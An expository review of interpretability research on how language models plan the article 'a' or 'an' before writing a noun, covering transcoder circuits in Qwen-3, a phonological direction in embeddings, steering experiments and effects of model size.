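These findings support the claim that neuron 892 produces " an" more strongly than the claim that it is the only neuron that matters. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. If articles work the same way in current models, switching off the best " an" neuron might change little because others would still produce the token. A better test would switch off all the neurons that promote " an", whether through positive or negative activations.

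## Does the model represent the noun before it writes the article?

GPT-2 could copy "apple" from Miller and Neo's prompt, but a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to come up with "accountant" itself. Hanna and Ameisen looked for that noun inside Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, just before the model writes the article. They studied five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They wanted to know which concepts are active at "is" and which of those lead to "an", so they had to look at more than a single neuron.

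### How a transcoder splits a layer into features

The neurons in an MLP layer are rarely exactly zero, so a list of the active ones at "is" would be long and hard to interpret. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the layer with a transcoder, a wider network that approximates the layer with only a few units active at a time. They used it on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

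A transcoder works in two steps. It encodes the MLP's input *h* as a list of feature activations *z*, then decodes that list into *y′*, its estimate of the MLP's true output *y*:

*z* = *f*(W₁*h* + b₁)

*y′* = W₂*z* + b₂

In the Qwen-3 transcoders, *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W₁ is the direction that one feature reads from, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction it writes to. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants b₁ and b₂ to bring *y′* close to *y*, but doesn't change the language model. A penalty on large activations pushes most activations to zero. Each layer of a Qwen-3 model has its own transcoder, with 163,840 features.

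Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises. They find those tokens with the same dot product as Miller and Neo's congruence, using a column of W₂ in place of a neuron's output weights. A feature that activates on the word "accountant" gets the label "accountant", and one that raises the score of " an" gets the label *say "an"*.

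Some neurons are interpretable too, but transcoders seem better at capturing narrow concepts. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched for transcoder features and neurons that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in the text that activated that feature most. Single neurons almost never did. A particular profession may be a similarly narrow concept, though the researchers didn't test that.

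### Tracing effects from one feature to the next

A list of active features doesn't show which ones affect the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, for calculating each feature's effect. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) implemented the method in *circuit-tracer*, open-source software that handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen then used the software on Qwen-3.

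For a given prompt, the software replaces every MLP with its transcoder plus an error term, *y* − *y′*, which is whatever the transcoder missed. The error terms make the resulting copy's output exactly match the original model's, but only on that prompt.

Two other parts of the network still make effects hard to add up. One is the attention pattern, which sets how much each position takes from each earlier one. The other is normalization, which divides each vector by a measure of its size. The software records the attention patterns and the divisors in the original run and holds them fixed. Between any two features there are then only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so the effect of one on the other is exact:

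direct effect = (activation of the source) × (what the source writes · what the target reads)

The dot is a dot product, taken after the fixed attention and rescaling have carried the source's output to the target. To use invented figures, if an "accountant" feature has an activation of 4 and this dot product is 0.5, the feature adds 2 to the input of a *say "an"* feature. Apart from constants, a feature's input is the sum of such effects from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error terms. The same formula gives effects on a logit if what the target reads is taken to be the token's output vector minus the average output vector for the vocabulary.

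The result is a graph with numbers on its edges, called a feature circuit. Hanna and Ameisen limited each circuit to the 7,500 most influential features and hid the less important of these when they inspected it. Tracing a prompt took seconds in the smallest model and a minute or two in the largest.

Because attention is frozen, the circuit can show that information from "financial records" reaches "is", but not why the model attended to those words. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It omits the more interesting fact that the model attended to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt".

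### The circuit for "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen wrote prompts for 108 professions, of which 86 take "a" and 22 take "an". They added 350 concrete nouns, 267 with "a" and 83 with "an". They generated the descriptions with Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then filtered them by hand and rewrote any that were too vague.

A prompt that ends in "is" can continue without an article, and the models often left it out. The researchers therefore put one randomly chosen example from the dataset before each prompt, to make clear that an article and a noun should follow. In the case they show in detail, the full input is "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The example may also encourage the model to write "a", since that is the article in about three quarters of the dataset. If the model learns from the example that an article should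 come next, it does so through attention, so the circuit can only partly explain that step.

On this input, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an". Its circuit contains features for "accountant", which activate features labeled *say "acc"* that raise the logit of that word or its beginning. These lead to features that raise the logit of " an". So the path runs from the noun to the article, although the model writes the article first.

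The features for "accountant" don't seem to be specific to planning. They appear to represent the word wherever it is relevant, and Hanna and Ameisen also call them the "accounting" feature. This leaves some doubt, because a prompt about financial records could activate a feature for accounting as a topic even if the model had not represented a particular noun. The *say "acc"* features are harder to explain this way. "Accountant" would be a poor next word after "is", so a feature that raises its score there is of little direct use for predicting the next token. It makes more sense as preparation for the noun, or as a by-product of a computation the model needs one step later.

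### Turning the noun's features off and up

The circuit is only a hypothesis about the real model. Hanna and Ameisen could label only some of the circuits by hand, so they used an automatic rule to test the whole dataset. A feature counts as a planning feature if it is active at the final "is" and meets at least one of two conditions: it raises the score of the expected noun or of a token that begins it, or the noun appears in five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. The rule found features similar to those the researchers had picked by hand. But it could also count some topic features as planning features, since "accountant" is a common word in texts about accounting.

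They then changed these features in the original model. If *z′* is the list of activations after the change, the intervention adds W₂(*z′* − *z*) to the MLP's output, and the model continues from there. The transcoder determines which direction to change, but the effect on the article comes from the model's own later layers.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model's planning features help to produce the article. Where the model had chosen the right article, they set the features to zero, which should make that article less likely if the features help to produce it. Where it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied the features by five, which should make the right article more likely. Both changes had the expected effect, but almost only on prompts that call for "an". On those prompts, multiplying the features by five improved performance drastically, and slightly more in the larger models.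 It also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often write "a" where "an" belongs.

At least some of the probability of "an" depends on the noun's features, because losing them would not have affected a model that chose "an" purely by direct association.

Any large change to a network can alter its output, so the researchers repeated both interventions on the same number of randomly chosen features that were active at "is". Zeroing these features occasionally did harm, but multiplying them by five did not help. This rules out the idea that strong amplification of any kind produces "an". The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because most random features probably have nothing to do with nouns. A stricter test would amplify the features for "banker" in the sentence about financial records and check that "an" does not become more likely. Hanna and Ameisen swapped one noun's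 features for another's in a small test on Chinese, but not in this experiment.

A simple explanation for the lack of an effect on "a" prompts is that "a" is much more common in English, so the model can write it by default and needs the noun only to choose "an". Multiplying by five also had few errors to correct on these prompts, since every model got more than 80% of them right. Whatever the reason, the evidence for backward planning covers only the choice of "an". A model may represent "banker" at "is" and later write "a banker", but these interventions don't indicate that "banker" caused the "a".

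### How much of the circuit passes through the noun

The circuits also allow an estimate of how much the planning features matter without changing the model. Ameisen and colleagues take the sizes of all direct effects that enter a node and scale them to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its links. If the *say "an"* features supply 30% of the input to a logit, and "accountant" features supply 40% of theirs, that path has a strength of 0.12. With all the scaled links in a matrix A, the total over paths of every length is

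A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In an 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues compared these totals with what happened to later features when they ablated earlier ones. The rank correlation was 0.72, so influence in the graph is a reasonable guide to real effects, if not an exact one.

Hanna and Ameisen measured what share of the flow from the input to the logits passes through planning features. On "an" prompts, the share was larger when the model chose the right article than when it chose the wrong one. On "a" prompts, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, although about as many planning features were active. This agrees with the interventions, in which only "an" depended on the noun.

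The share was never large, and Hanna and Ameisen think this is because much of the flow passes through features that detect the need for an article and raise the scores of both forms. A small share can still decide which article the model writes. Suppose the features that raise both scores add 6 to the logits of " a" and " an", while the "accountant" features add 1 to " an" alone. The noun then accounts for only a seventh of the increase in the logit of " an". But the 6 doesn't affect the choice between the articles, because it is added to both, and the extra 1 multiplies the odds of " an" over " a" by 2.7.

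A more direct measure would trace the difference between the logits for "a" and "an", which would remove the part they share. The software of Hanna and colleagues can do this, but Hanna and Ameisen traced the most likely next tokens instead. Their percentages therefore reflect both whether an article comes next and which one it is.

### Does "accountant" simply point toward "an"?

The noun's features could affect the article in a simpler way. The vector that an "accountant" feature writes might resemble the output vector for " an", as neuron 892's output does in GPT-2. The feature would then raise the logit of " an" directly, without any *say "an"* features in between. Together with other features that raise the logits of both articles, this would be enough to choose the right one.

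Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding the model's other features at their original values, so the change could affect the logits directly but couldn't activate any later features. The effects were much weaker than before. Zeroing the planning features did less harm, and multiplying them by five made the right article less likely about as often as it made it more likely. If the "accountant" features directly and reliably raised the probability of " an", amplifying them should have made " an" more likely.

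Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features, and the *say "an"* features are the obvious candidates. The comparison doesn't depend on how those features are labeled. If a change works when later layers can respond and mostly fails when they can't, something in those layers must carry the effect, even if the transcoders missed it.

The simpler account would also have been consistent with planning, since a representation of the noun would still have caused the article. The test matters because it shows how the model gets from the noun to the article. The model seems to work out the article in a separate step, which can use other information, such as whether the sentence needs an article at all.

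### The same features in a story

Hanna and Ameisen also amplified planning features from the article task while the models continued texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. This often made the models write the corresponding noun, even though the setting had nothing to do with professions or definitions, but they seldom put "a" or "an" before it.

Hanna and Ameisen take this as further evidence that planning features don't raise the articles' scores directly. It is weaker evidence than the test with frozen features, because even directly raising the score of " an" would often have no visible effect in a story. Suppose steering adds 2 to the logit of " an". After "is" in the article task, where " an" might start at 20% and " a" at 80%, this would raise " an" to about 65%. In the middle of a story, where " an" might start at 0.1%, the same increase would raise it only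 to about 0.7%. Steering also raises the noun's score, so the model may write the noun immediately, without an article.

With either mechanism, the noun's features can tip the choice between "a" and "an" when the sentence already calls for an article, but they rarely create the need for one. In the prompts about professions, the example sentence and the word "is" already call for an article, so the expected noun only has to determine its form. This is a very limited kind of planning, in which the model fits the article to the noun but doesn't arrange the sentence so that the noun can appear.

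### Errors, labels and easy prompts

All of this depends on how well the transcoders describe the model. Their error terms pass information to later features, but the circuit doesn't show where that information came from. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from another model in which per-layer transcoders, the kind used for Qwen-3, had a replacement score of 0.37. This score is roughly the share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt through features alone. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers, scored 0.61. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes older circuits in which removing the error terms severely disrupted the model. An important step toward "an" could therefore be in the error terms, which have no labels.

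A transcoder can also produce the right output by a different method from the model's. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by different methods. The ICML paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates one such failure in a toy model, where a cross-layer transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. In the article circuit, that would hide the step between "accountant" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen avoided this particular risk by using a separate transcoder for each layer.

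Shabalin and Piotrowski's study of 13 open transcoders raises a more general doubt. They found that many features in late layers are close copies of single neurons. In late layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B, such copies make up more than half of all feature activations. The other features vary more between training runs and match the MLP's own computation less well. The researchers also call the Qwen transcoders they tested weak. A *say "an"* feature could well be a copy of a neuron like 892, whereas "accountant" may be one of the less stable features, and a newly trained transcoder might divide the same activity differently. Hanna and Ameisen's interventions reduce this worry, since removing an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to affect "an" so selectively. The interventions show that the direction matters, but not that "accountant" describes it exactly.

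The labels are also partly a matter of judgment. Ameisen and colleagues misread some features even in simple addition, where they could check every case. They thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They also studied twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature promoting that word was active in all twelve. The *say "an"* group in a circuit may likewise consist of several features for different contexts, which the researchers combined because they have the same effect on this prompt.

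Hanna and Ameisen studied only Qwen-3, because similarly capable models from other families lacked transcoders. They expect some circuits to generalize, and a different task provides some evidence for this. Hanna and colleagues asked Google's Gemma-2 2B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they suppressed the model's features for Texas and amplified those for California, its most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which agrees with earlier findings in Claude. Kim and Lee used another method and found that Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma models also anticipate the trigger word before they write the article, but they did not trace a circuit.

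The prompts make the task easier to interpret than ordinary text because the researchers rewrote vague descriptions, so most prompts have one strongly expected noun. Given the correct article, the models with more than 4 billion parameters wrote that noun over 80% of the time. The automatic rule also searched only for features of the expected noun. If features for "auditor" were also active at "is", the rule would not have counted them, and zeroing the "accountant" features would have left them in place. In some prompts, Hanna and Ameisen found no features for the expected noun. The model may have represented another noun there, or the transcoders may have missed its representation of the expected one.

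## How does the model know the sound of a word it has not written?

In Hanna and Ameisen's circuit, the features for "accountant" lead to features that raise the score of " an", so something in the model has to connect "accountant" with a vowel sound. But a model trained only on text receives neither the sounds of words nor their letters. Each token reaches the network as a number that selects a stored vector, the token's embedding. Models write "an hour" and "a university" even though nothing in the number for " hour" indicates that the word has an h, let alone that the h is silent.

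Kim and Lee studied this in three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B). They looked for information about sound in the embeddings, tested whether it affects the choice of "a" or "an", and asked whether the models use it for a word they haven't written yet.

### What text reveals about letters and sounds

A token's embedding contains information about its spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained classifiers to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. The classifiers did well, and did better on larger models. Kaushal and Mahowald think models learn about letters partly because certain letters are correlated with certain parts of speech, and partly because related strings split into tokens in different ways. For example, a misspelled word may split into smaller tokens that reveal some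 of its letters.

The first letter seems to be the easiest to recover. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reports predicting it from the embedding more than 80% of the time in three of four models with about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell with each later letter. The first letter is also the useful one for choosing an article, because it rarely suggests the wrong form.

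Embeddings also carry information about pronunciation. In McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, a linear classifier identified the speech sounds of about 96% of single-token words from their embeddings in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 42% for the same kind of classifier on random embeddings. The researchers then shifted the embedding of "leet" away from its own vowel and toward the vowel of "let", and asked the model for rhymes. As they increased the shift, the model's answers tended to change from words with the "leet" vowel to words with the "let" vowel.

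Tokenization does make it harder for a model to represent how words sound, though. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether two words rhyme, using only rhymes whose last three letters differ. In the smallest GPT-2, the best accuracy was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy rose to 79% when they put slashes between the letters, which made the model read the words letter by letter.

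The training text contains many examples of "an hour" and "a university", so a model can learn directly which article goes with each common word, without learning anything about how the word sounds. It is therefore hard to tell whether a model that gets "an hour" right has learned a general rule, a list of words, or something in between.

### One direction separates "hour" from "house"

Kim and Lee began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each entry of an embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a direction in the space of embeddings, and the classifier's output depends on how far an embedding extends along it. They scaled this direction to length 1 and called it **d**.

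To label the tokens, they counted which article came before each one in Wikipedia. They kept a token if it followed an article at least 30 times and the article was the same in at least 95% of those cases. Then they trained the classifier only on tokens whose first letter fits the article, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "unique". The classifier got nearly all the exceptions right, whereas it would have gotten every one wrong if it had only learned to detect vowel letters. It missed "heir" and "honors" in Qwen and the fragment "hei" in Gemma.

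A property can also be spread over several directions, so that a new classifier still finds it after the first direction is gone. Kim and Lee therefore subtracted each embedding's component along **d** and trained another classifier on what was left. They tested it on ordinary tokens that they had held out from training:

| Model | Exceptions correct with **d** | Accuracy on ordinary tokens without **d** | Chance level |
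|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41 of 41 | 40.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39 of 41 | 38.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 49 of 50 | 51.7% | 56.9% |

With **d** in place, accuracy on ordinary tokens was above 99.8% in all three models. About four in five of these tokens take "a", so the chance level isn't 50%. Kim and Lee measured it by shuffling the labels 200 times and retraining the classifier each time.

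The new classifiers did worse than chance, probably because Kim and Lee had fitted **d** to all the ordinary tokens, including the ones they later held out, so removing it left patterns that pointed slightly the wrong way. A small neural network, which can find more complicated patterns, also stayed near chance on the exceptions once **d** was gone. It averaged 49% to 54% over the two classes, compared with 98% or more before.

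The removal seems to have taken out information about the first letter too. If the embeddings had still separated vowel letters from consonant letters in some other direction, the new linear classifier could have used that direction, because spelling and article agree for all the ordinary tokens. This is a little surprising given Hiraoka and Inui's results, but they studied larger models and found that a linear classifier couldn't extract letters from the embeddings at all.

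Kim and Lee call **d** a phonological direction, meaning that it encodes sound. Their test shows that it encodes more than spelling. But the labels came from articles, not from a pronouncing dictionary, so **d** might instead separate words that follow "an" from words that follow "a". Such a direction would help a model predict the next word. After writing "an", the model has to raise the scores of the thousands of words that can follow it and lower those of the rest. It can raise them together if their output vectors share a component. All three models use the same vector to represent an input token and to score it as a possible next token, as GPT-2 does, so a direction that developed for scoring would also appear in the embeddings.

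The two descriptions make the same predictions for ordinary writing, but they differ for words that rarely follow an article, such as the verb "unify". If **d** encodes sound, "unify" should fall on the consonant side with "university". If **d** encodes the article, the model has had few examples from which to learn where "unify" belongs. Kim and Lee's minimum of 30 occurrences excludes most such words from the test. They list the corpus labels among their limitations, but mainly because some labels could be wrong.

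### A wug test with invented tokens

To check whether the models use **d** when they choose an article, Kim and Lee adapted a children's test from 1958. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, Berko showed children aged four to seven a drawing of a birdlike animal and told them it was a wug. She then showed them a drawing of two and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two". Because "wug" was an invented word, the children could not have memorized its plural, as they might have memorized "witches".

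In Berko's study, 91% of the children gave "wugs" as the plural of the invented word "wug". Just as many could give the plural of "glass", but only 36% could do the same for another invented word, "tass". So most of the children knew "glasses" but couldn't apply its pattern to a new word. A language model could likewise write "an hour" correctly without having a rule that extends to new words.

Researchers had already tested language models on invented words. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) used made-up adjectives absent from GPT-J's training text and compared the probabilities of two nouns formed from each, one ending in "-ness". It concluded that the model chooses between such nouns by analogy with similar words. But made-up spellings consist of tokens the model already knows, so in a test of articles, the model could choose "a"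 or "an" from what it had learned about the first token. Kim and Lee avoided this problem by inventing embeddings instead of spellings.

They drew a random vector *z* from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings of real trigger words. They then removed its component along **d** and put back an amount *α* of their own choosing:

*z̃* = *z* − (*z* · **d**)**d**

*z*(*α*) = *z̃* + *α***d**

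Suppose that words that take "a" average −1 along the direction **d** and words that take "an" average +1 (these figures are invented). If the vector *z* has a component of 0.3 along **d**, the first step sets that component to 0, and the second can set it to −1, +1 or anything in between. The rest of *z* stays the same, so any change in the article must come from the change along **d**.

Kim and Lee made 500 such vectors and gave each one 30 values of *α*, from somewhat below the average for "a" words to somewhat above the average for "an" words. They stored the vector as the embedding of a spare token and put that token in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …". The model had to translate the sentence into English, starting from "I saw". Chinese doesn't distinguish between "a" and "an", so the sentence contained no clue about which to use.

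Kim and Lee measured the probability of "an" minus the probability of "a". At the average for "a" words, the difference was strongly negative in all three models, and "a" was the top choice for almost every vector. At the average for "an" words, the difference was positive, and "an" was the top choice for most vectors. The preference for "an" was weaker, which they attribute to "a" being much more common in English. Similar experiments in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French also shifted the models' choices.

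Memorized pairs of articles and words can't explain this result. Analogy with one familiar word is also an unlikely explanation, because the invented vectors weren't close to any real token. Their cosine similarity to the nearest one averaged about 0.2, compared with about 0.7 for real words and their nearest neighbors, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The models seem to follow a general rule that any word with enough of **d** takes "an". Kim and Lee call the behavior "rule-like" but don't claim that the network stores a rule in symbols.

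However, the test doesn't show whether **d** represents sound. A model that had sorted its vocabulary into "a" words and "an" words, as French sorts nouns into masculine and feminine, would respond to the invented tokens the same way.

### A forecast of the word after the article

In the wug test, the word is already in the prompt. To study words the model has yet to write, Kim and Lee used a method from *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which tested how much a single internal state reveals about later tokens. For example, the next token after "Madison Square Garden is located in" is "New", and *Future Lens* tried to predict "York" from the state at "in". In the model GPT-J-6B, its best method predicted later tokens with more than 48% accuracy at some layers. A simple table of the token that most often follows each token predicted the token after next with 20% accuracy.

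That method involved inserting the state into another text behind a specially trained prompt. Kim and Lee chose a simpler one from the same paper, a linear map between two states. Let *t* be the position just before the article, such as "is" in the sentence about financial records, and *t* + 1 the position of the article. The map takes the state after layer *ℓ* at "is" and estimates the final state at the article, the one from which the model predicts the trigger word:

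*F*(*h*) = *Wh* + *b*

Kim and Lee trained a separate map for each layer. To train it, they ran the estimated state through the model's own final scoring step, *D*, and compared the resulting probabilities with *P*, the ones the model actually gives for the trigger word once the article is there. The training loss is the average of

KL(*P* ‖ *D*(*F*(*h*)))

The KL divergence is the extra surprisal from predicting with the map's probabilities when the model's are the right ones. In the earlier example with four nouns, the probabilities after "an" were 0.83 for "accountant" and 0.17 for "auditor". A map that gave each 0.5 would have a loss of about 0.35 bits, and a perfect map would have a loss of zero.

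Kim and Lee trained on 90,000 Wikipedia examples per model and tested on another 10,000. Each example included one earlier sentence as context, and half used "a" and half "an". In the late layers, the actual trigger word was among the map's five most likely tokens in up to about 90% of cases. Maps trained on randomly chosen tokens instead of the article were much worse at predicting the token that follows.

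The 90% doesn't apply to ordinary text, because Kim and Lee, following Pal and colleagues, kept an example only if the article was the model's top prediction and the trigger word was its top prediction once the article was there. In one of their examples, a character "appears in Multiversity as a member of the Justice League", where few other words would fit.

Pal and colleagues found that accuracy in predicting the token after next depended heavily on the model's confidence in the next token. Accuracy was 26% where the model gave the next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where that probability was above 90%. Even within Kim and Lee's selection, a place among the top five doesn't show whether the model gave most of the probability to one word or spread it over several.

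The comparison with random tokens also needs some caution. The map for articles only has to predict what follows "a" or "an", which is usually a noun or an adjective. The other map, also linear and the same size, has to predict what follows any token. This could be harder even if the model computed equally far ahead in both cases. So the results show that the state before an article contains a good deal of information about the trigger word, but they don't show how unusual articles are in this respect.

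### Carrying the sound direction back

Kim and Lee next wanted to see whether changing the part of the forecast that concerns sound would change the article. They knew the direction for sound at the article's position, since **d** separates the output vectors of the words that can come next, but they needed the matching direction one token earlier.

For this they required the matrix *W* to be orthogonal, which means that *WᵀW* is the identity matrix. Such a matrix can rotate or mirror the space but can't stretch it, and its transpose *Wᵀ* reverses it exactly. The requirement cost the map little accuracy in the layers where it worked best. Leaving aside the constant *b* and the final rescaling, the direction at "is" that turns into **d** at the article is

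**s** = *Wᵀ***d**

Kim and Lee measured how far the states before "a" and the states before "an" extend along **s** on average. Then they took 1,000 test cases in which the model favored "a" and 1,000 in which it favored "an". In each case they replaced the component along **s** with the average for the other article and left the rest of the state alone:

*h̃* = *h* − (*h* · **s**)**s** + *α***s**

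Here *α* is the other article's average. The model then continued from the altered state. At each model's best layer, which was always a late one, the top choice switched to the other article in roughly 84% to 90% of cases.

Kim and Lee repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, partly because the three small models use the same vector to read a token and to score it. This let them take **d** from the embeddings and use it as an output direction. The larger Llama has separate vectors for reading and scoring, so they fitted **d** to the output vectors directly. The trigger word was among the map's top five in up to 81.8% of cases, compared with 45.1% for random tokens. Steering two layers before the end switched 79.7% of "a" choices to "an" and 92.5% of "an" choices to "a".

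Kim and Lee conclude that the model predicts the trigger word and uses its sound to choose the article. Their experiment doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. In their examples, the article nearly always agrees with the first sound of the word after it. By the late layers, the state at "is" already favors one article, and a map that has to predict the word after the article can use that information as a clue to how the word begins. In that case **s** would partly be the direction for the article itself, and steering along it would flip the article whether or not the model had predicted a noun.

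The timing fits either explanation. In the 70-billion-parameter model, as in the smaller ones, the forecast appears in earlier layers than the steering effect, which is confined to the last few. This order would occur if the model first works out the word and then derives the article from it, or if **s** only matters once the model is computing the scores of the two articles. Removing from **s** whatever it shares with the output vectors of " a" and " an", then steering with the remainder, could help distinguish the two explanations.

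Hanna and Ameisen avoided this problem by changing the noun's own features, but they didn't isolate its sound. Kim and Lee isolated something that behaves like sound, but the link from a particular unwritten noun to the article is weaker in their experiment. The two studies make a better case together than either alone, though they examined different models.

Kim and Lee also point out that the map is an auxiliary probe they trained, so it gives only a limited account of what the model does internally. It doesn't identify the attention heads or neurons that produce the forecast, or those that turn it into an article. They leave identifying this circuit for later work.

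### Using sound without reporting it

People can use the first sound of a word to choose an article, and they can also say what that sound is. Kim and Lee tested whether **d** serves both purposes in the three small models. They used the same 500 invented embeddings and the same values of *α*, but now asked a yes-or-no question about whether the noun begins with a consonant sound in English pronunciation. Another version asked about a vowel sound.

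Changing **d** affected the answers only weakly and inconsistently. Although the same change had shifted the choice of article, the answers didn't move steadily toward "yes" for a vowel sound as the amount of **d** increased. Kim and Lee infer that models may use sound when they write without being able to report it. They suggest that the two abilities come from different parts of the training text, since a model can learn articles from the words that follow them but learns to talk about sounds from descriptions of pronunciation.

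The format of the question may be part of the reason. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested whether 17 models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters can identify which word to stress. For example, the answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?" should stress the recipient, "senator", rather than "book". Every model did better than chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities it gave to the correctly and incorrectly stressed sentences. When he asked for a judgment instead, the small models did much worse, and yes-or-no questions generally worked less well than a choice between two sentences. Kim and Lee asked models with 1 to 3 billion parameters yes-or-no questions about invented tokens only, so it isn't clear whether these models could have answered correctly about real words such as "hour" or "banana".

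Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested grammar in 21 models with up to 405 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities each model gave to a correct and an incorrect sentence, and they also asked the model about the sentences. Most models were accurate on both tests, but the two results for each sentence pair agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

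Invented tokens may also be poorly suited to questions about pronunciation. McLaughlin and colleagues found separate directions for individual speech sounds in the embeddings of a smaller Llama, and shifting a word along them changed its rhymes. Kim and Lee's invented vectors are random in every direction except **d**. If a model uses those other directions to answer questions about sound, changing **d** alone would have little effect on its answers. That would also support the view that **d** relates more to a word's article than to its sound.

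Chinese provides an example of the opposite split, in which models can report how characters sound but have trouble using that knowledge. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) asked models to write out the pronunciation of 5,345 characters, and the models generally did better than people. The researchers then replaced the characters of common four-character idioms with others that sound the same, which turned the idioms into nonsense on paper. Native speakers recovered nearly all the originals, but the models did much worse.

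Both splits are consistent with Kim and Lee's explanation. English text shows which article goes with a word whenever they occur together, but it seldom states what sound the word begins with. Chinese dictionaries give each character's pronunciation, but few texts rewrite a whole idiom in characters chosen only for their sound.

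## How large must a model be, and why is "an" harder than "a"?

Two studies from 2026 differ widely on how large a model must be to match the article to a noun it has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models choose "an" reliably only from about 14 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in all 23 models they tested, the smallest of which has 1 billion. Both findings can be right because the teams measured different things, and the gap has a lot to do with "an" being rarer than "a".

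### Five sizes of Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen recorded which token each model predicted after their 458 descriptions of professions and objects. They scored "a" and "an" separately by recall. Recall for "an" is the share of prompts requiring "an" on which the model predicted it. A single overall score would have hidden failures on "an", because 353 of the 458 nouns take "a" and a model that always chose "a" would still get 77% right.

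The two smallest models did just that and chose "a" every time:

| Parameters | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" | Active features for the noun when "an" is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | above 0.8 | zero | very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | above 0.8 | in between, rising with size | many when the model is right, notably fewer when it is wrong |
| 14 billion | above 0.8 | above 0.8 | many in both cases, slightly fewer when it is wrong |

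Recall of "an" rises smoothly through the middle model sizes, with no sudden jump at 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen place the beginnings of simple planning at 4 to 8 billion. These figures come from a single family of models, and another family trained on different text might reach the same recall at a different size.

### What the middle sizes lack

Hanna and Ameisen call the circuits of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models "nascent" because the parts exist but don't reliably produce "an". They considered whether the model activates its features for "accountant" too weakly, or whether those features are active but poorly connected to the ones that raise the score of " an".

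To check the first possibility, Hanna and Ameisen counted the active planning features on prompts that call for "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer of these features active when they got the article wrong than when they got it right (last column of the table). Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models fail at least partly because they don't activate enough features for the noun.

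Their earlier interventions suggest the same thing. Multiplying the planning features by five made "an" more likely in these two models, which would be very unlikely if nothing connected the noun to the article. The connection seems to exist, but the signal that reaches it is often too weak.

The 14-billion-parameter model, by contrast, has nearly as many planning features active when it is wrong as when it is right, so a failure to plan the noun can't explain most of its remaining errors. Those errors probably arise later in the computation, perhaps because something else in the prompt favors "a" more strongly than the planned noun favors "an".

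The feature counts have a weakness, though, because the rule for finding planning features covers only the noun in the dataset. Suppose that noun is "accountant", but the 8-billion-parameter model predicts "bookkeeper" after "Someone who handles financial records is". Few features for "accountant" will then be active, and the model will write "a", which is correct for "bookkeeper". Hanna and Ameisen would count this as a failure with too few planning features. Some of the difference between right and wrong cases may come from such mismatches.

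Comparing the counts across model sizes is also risky, because each layer has its own transcoder and a model with more layers has more places where a feature for "accountant" could appear. Comparing right and wrong cases within one model avoids this.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

The Qwen-3 models in these experiments were trained first to predict text and then to follow requests, which is called instruction tuning. The second stage might have changed how they choose articles, so Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions, which had only the first.

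The base models did slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones. Recall of "a" was similar, but the base models had consistently higher recall of "an" from 1.7 billion parameters upward. The instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model never wrote "an" correctly, so its base version must have done so at least occasionally. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the instruction-tuned model's failure to produce "an" here.

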